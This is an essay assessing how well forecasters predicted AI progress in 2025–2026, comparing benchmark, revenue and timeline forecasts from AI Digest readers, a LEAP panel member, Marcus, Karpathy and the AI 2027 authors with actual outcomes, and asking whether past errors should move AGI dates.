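Forecasters now answer hundreds of questions about AI whose answers will be known within a year or two. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked readers to predict benchmark scores and other figures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed the 421 sets of answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel similar questions, and Todd, a panel member, compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what had happened by October 2026.

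In the table, FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software bugs to fix. Cybench tests skill in breaking into computer systems, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of programming problems.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest readers) | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% (AI Digest readers) | 80.9% |
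| Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% (AI Digest readers) | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest readers) | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% (AI Digest readers) | 0.6% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
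| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI researchers and other experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. He suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen.

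He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the fast trend continued. He also misjudged how scores grow. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every half-year reaches 32% after two years, but a forecaster who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and adds two points each half-year expects only 10%.

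The AI Digest's readers predicted FrontierMath scores well, but they were an unusual group, since half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Those who expected it by then predicted the 2025 scores no better than those who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports how the project's own staff ranked among 413 entrants. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. These are strong results, but they show skill at predicting benchmark scores a year ahead, and people who expected HLMI at very different dates were similarly good at that.

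### Marcus and Karpathy

Todd, like the survey with its 2054 forecast, underestimated how soon AI would solve a famous mathematics problem, giving a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", but the Navier–Stokes proof came fourteen months later.

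Marcus has done better on other claims. At the start of 2025 he predicted that AGI wouldn't arrive that year, and it didn't, at least by a definition as demanding as LEAP's. He also argued that *AI 2027* was very unlikely to unfold as described. That was right but fairly safe, because at least one detail in a scenario with dozens of them is almost certain to be wrong.

Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, wrote in November 2025 that AGI would not come in 2027 and probably not this decade. Both claims are still open. He supported them by noting that even Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had moved to later dates. That support has weakened because Kokotajlo has since partly reversed the move. In the spring of 2026 his median date for the automation of coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project.

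In October 2025 Karpathy, who had helped to found OpenAI and led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. When Patel asked what was holding agents back, Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work." The exchange is quoted by FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that had contributed to the timelines in *AI 2027*. Its forecasters had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures Project's forecasters had.

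Early in 2026, Karpathy wrote that coding agents basically didn't work before December 2025 and basically had worked since. Within months, he had changed his mind about his main example. That doesn't refute his ten-year forecast, which runs to 2035 and depends on much more than coding.

### Scoring the optimists

Several predicted dates for AGI have passed since the 1960s. Discover's *The 4 Fallacies of Artificial Intelligence* lists two predictions for around 2025. In 2008 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted human-level AI by the mid-2020s. He was right by the standard in Chen and colleagues' comment in *Nature*, but wrong by LEAP's definition. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook's goal was to outperform people within ten years at vision, hearing, language and general cognition. The company clearly missed the general cognition part of that goal.

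Optimists who publish many small predictions are easier to assess. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 twelve-month forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the eight main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that openly available models would fade, as a clear miss. It also lists the evidence that would change each verdict.

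Kokotajlo had a good record before *AI 2027*. In 2021 he wrote an imagined history of the years to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as somewhat garbled but basically reasonable. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, worked on *AI 2027*, so this isn't a neutral verdict.

The AI Futures Project scores *AI 2027* by how fast real events unfold compared with the scenario. A pace of 50% means that a month of progress in the scenario took two months in reality. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the pace at about 65%. The scenario had a model scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the forecast, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than forecast.

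The project can use the pace to correct its dates. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding early in 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that takes

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months,

which gives late 2027. The project thought this too early, because it expected growth in computing and staff to slow, and its adjusted date was mid-2028.

The score depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, so the AI Futures Project averaged by category. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. By August 2026 the project estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, coding would be automated in mid-2027. Revenue was higher than in the scenario, however. According to Todd, the largest AI company was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with the scenario's $38 billion.

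A measure of pace leaves out predicted events that didn't happen. In the scenario, China's government had merged its leading AI projects by mid-2026, but the project has seen no sign of this. The leading American company had also secured itself against criminal gangs and disloyal staff, which the project doubts any company has done. The scenario's largest numerical error was in its forecast of public concern about AI, which hardly rose in the survey chosen to measure it.

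Cautious forecasters were right about the economy. Todd, like most of the panel, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Observer (2026), a review of *AI 2027* a year after its publication, makes a partial exception for people starting their careers. It says the scenario predicted disruption at the end of 2026 and underrated the disruption already building among entry-level workers. In late 2025, 5.7% of recent American graduates were unemployed, compared with 4.4% of workers overall. AI may explain only part of that gap.

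### Whether past errors should move today's dates

Most forecasters underestimated the pace of progress over the past two years, so their dates for AGI may also be too late. The LEAP panel's median answers imply roughly a 66% chance of AGI by 2076, with a median date of 2050. If the panel overestimates every wait by half, the 24 years to 2050 should be 16. The median then moves to 2042, and the chance by 2076 rises to about 80%, the most the panel's answers allow before 2100. If every wait should instead be half as long again, the median moves to 2062 and the chance by 2076 falls to about 52%.

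The recent record favours the first correction, but less strongly than the number of misses suggests, because the misses are not independent evidence. Benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue all rose faster than expected partly because the faster trend that began in 2024 continued. Forecasters have also started to adjust. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and predicted better afterwards, and the panel's superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact between 2025 and 2026. Moving their new dates earlier again would partly count the same evidence twice.

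The direction of the error has also changed before. The best-known forecasts of 1957 to 1967 were decades too early, and a reader in 2009 who corrected for that error would have agreed with the Melbourne students. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier again. Each move was a reasonable response to the latest evidence.

The sceptics' reasons are a better guide than their dates. When a sceptic says that AI will fail at a task with checkable answers, such as recognising objects or proving a theorem, the record since 2009 suggests the obstacle may last years rather than decades. There is much less reason to correct forecasts about work that only experienced people can judge, or about machines taking over whole occupations, because few of their target dates have passed and the cautious forecasts about jobs have been right so far.
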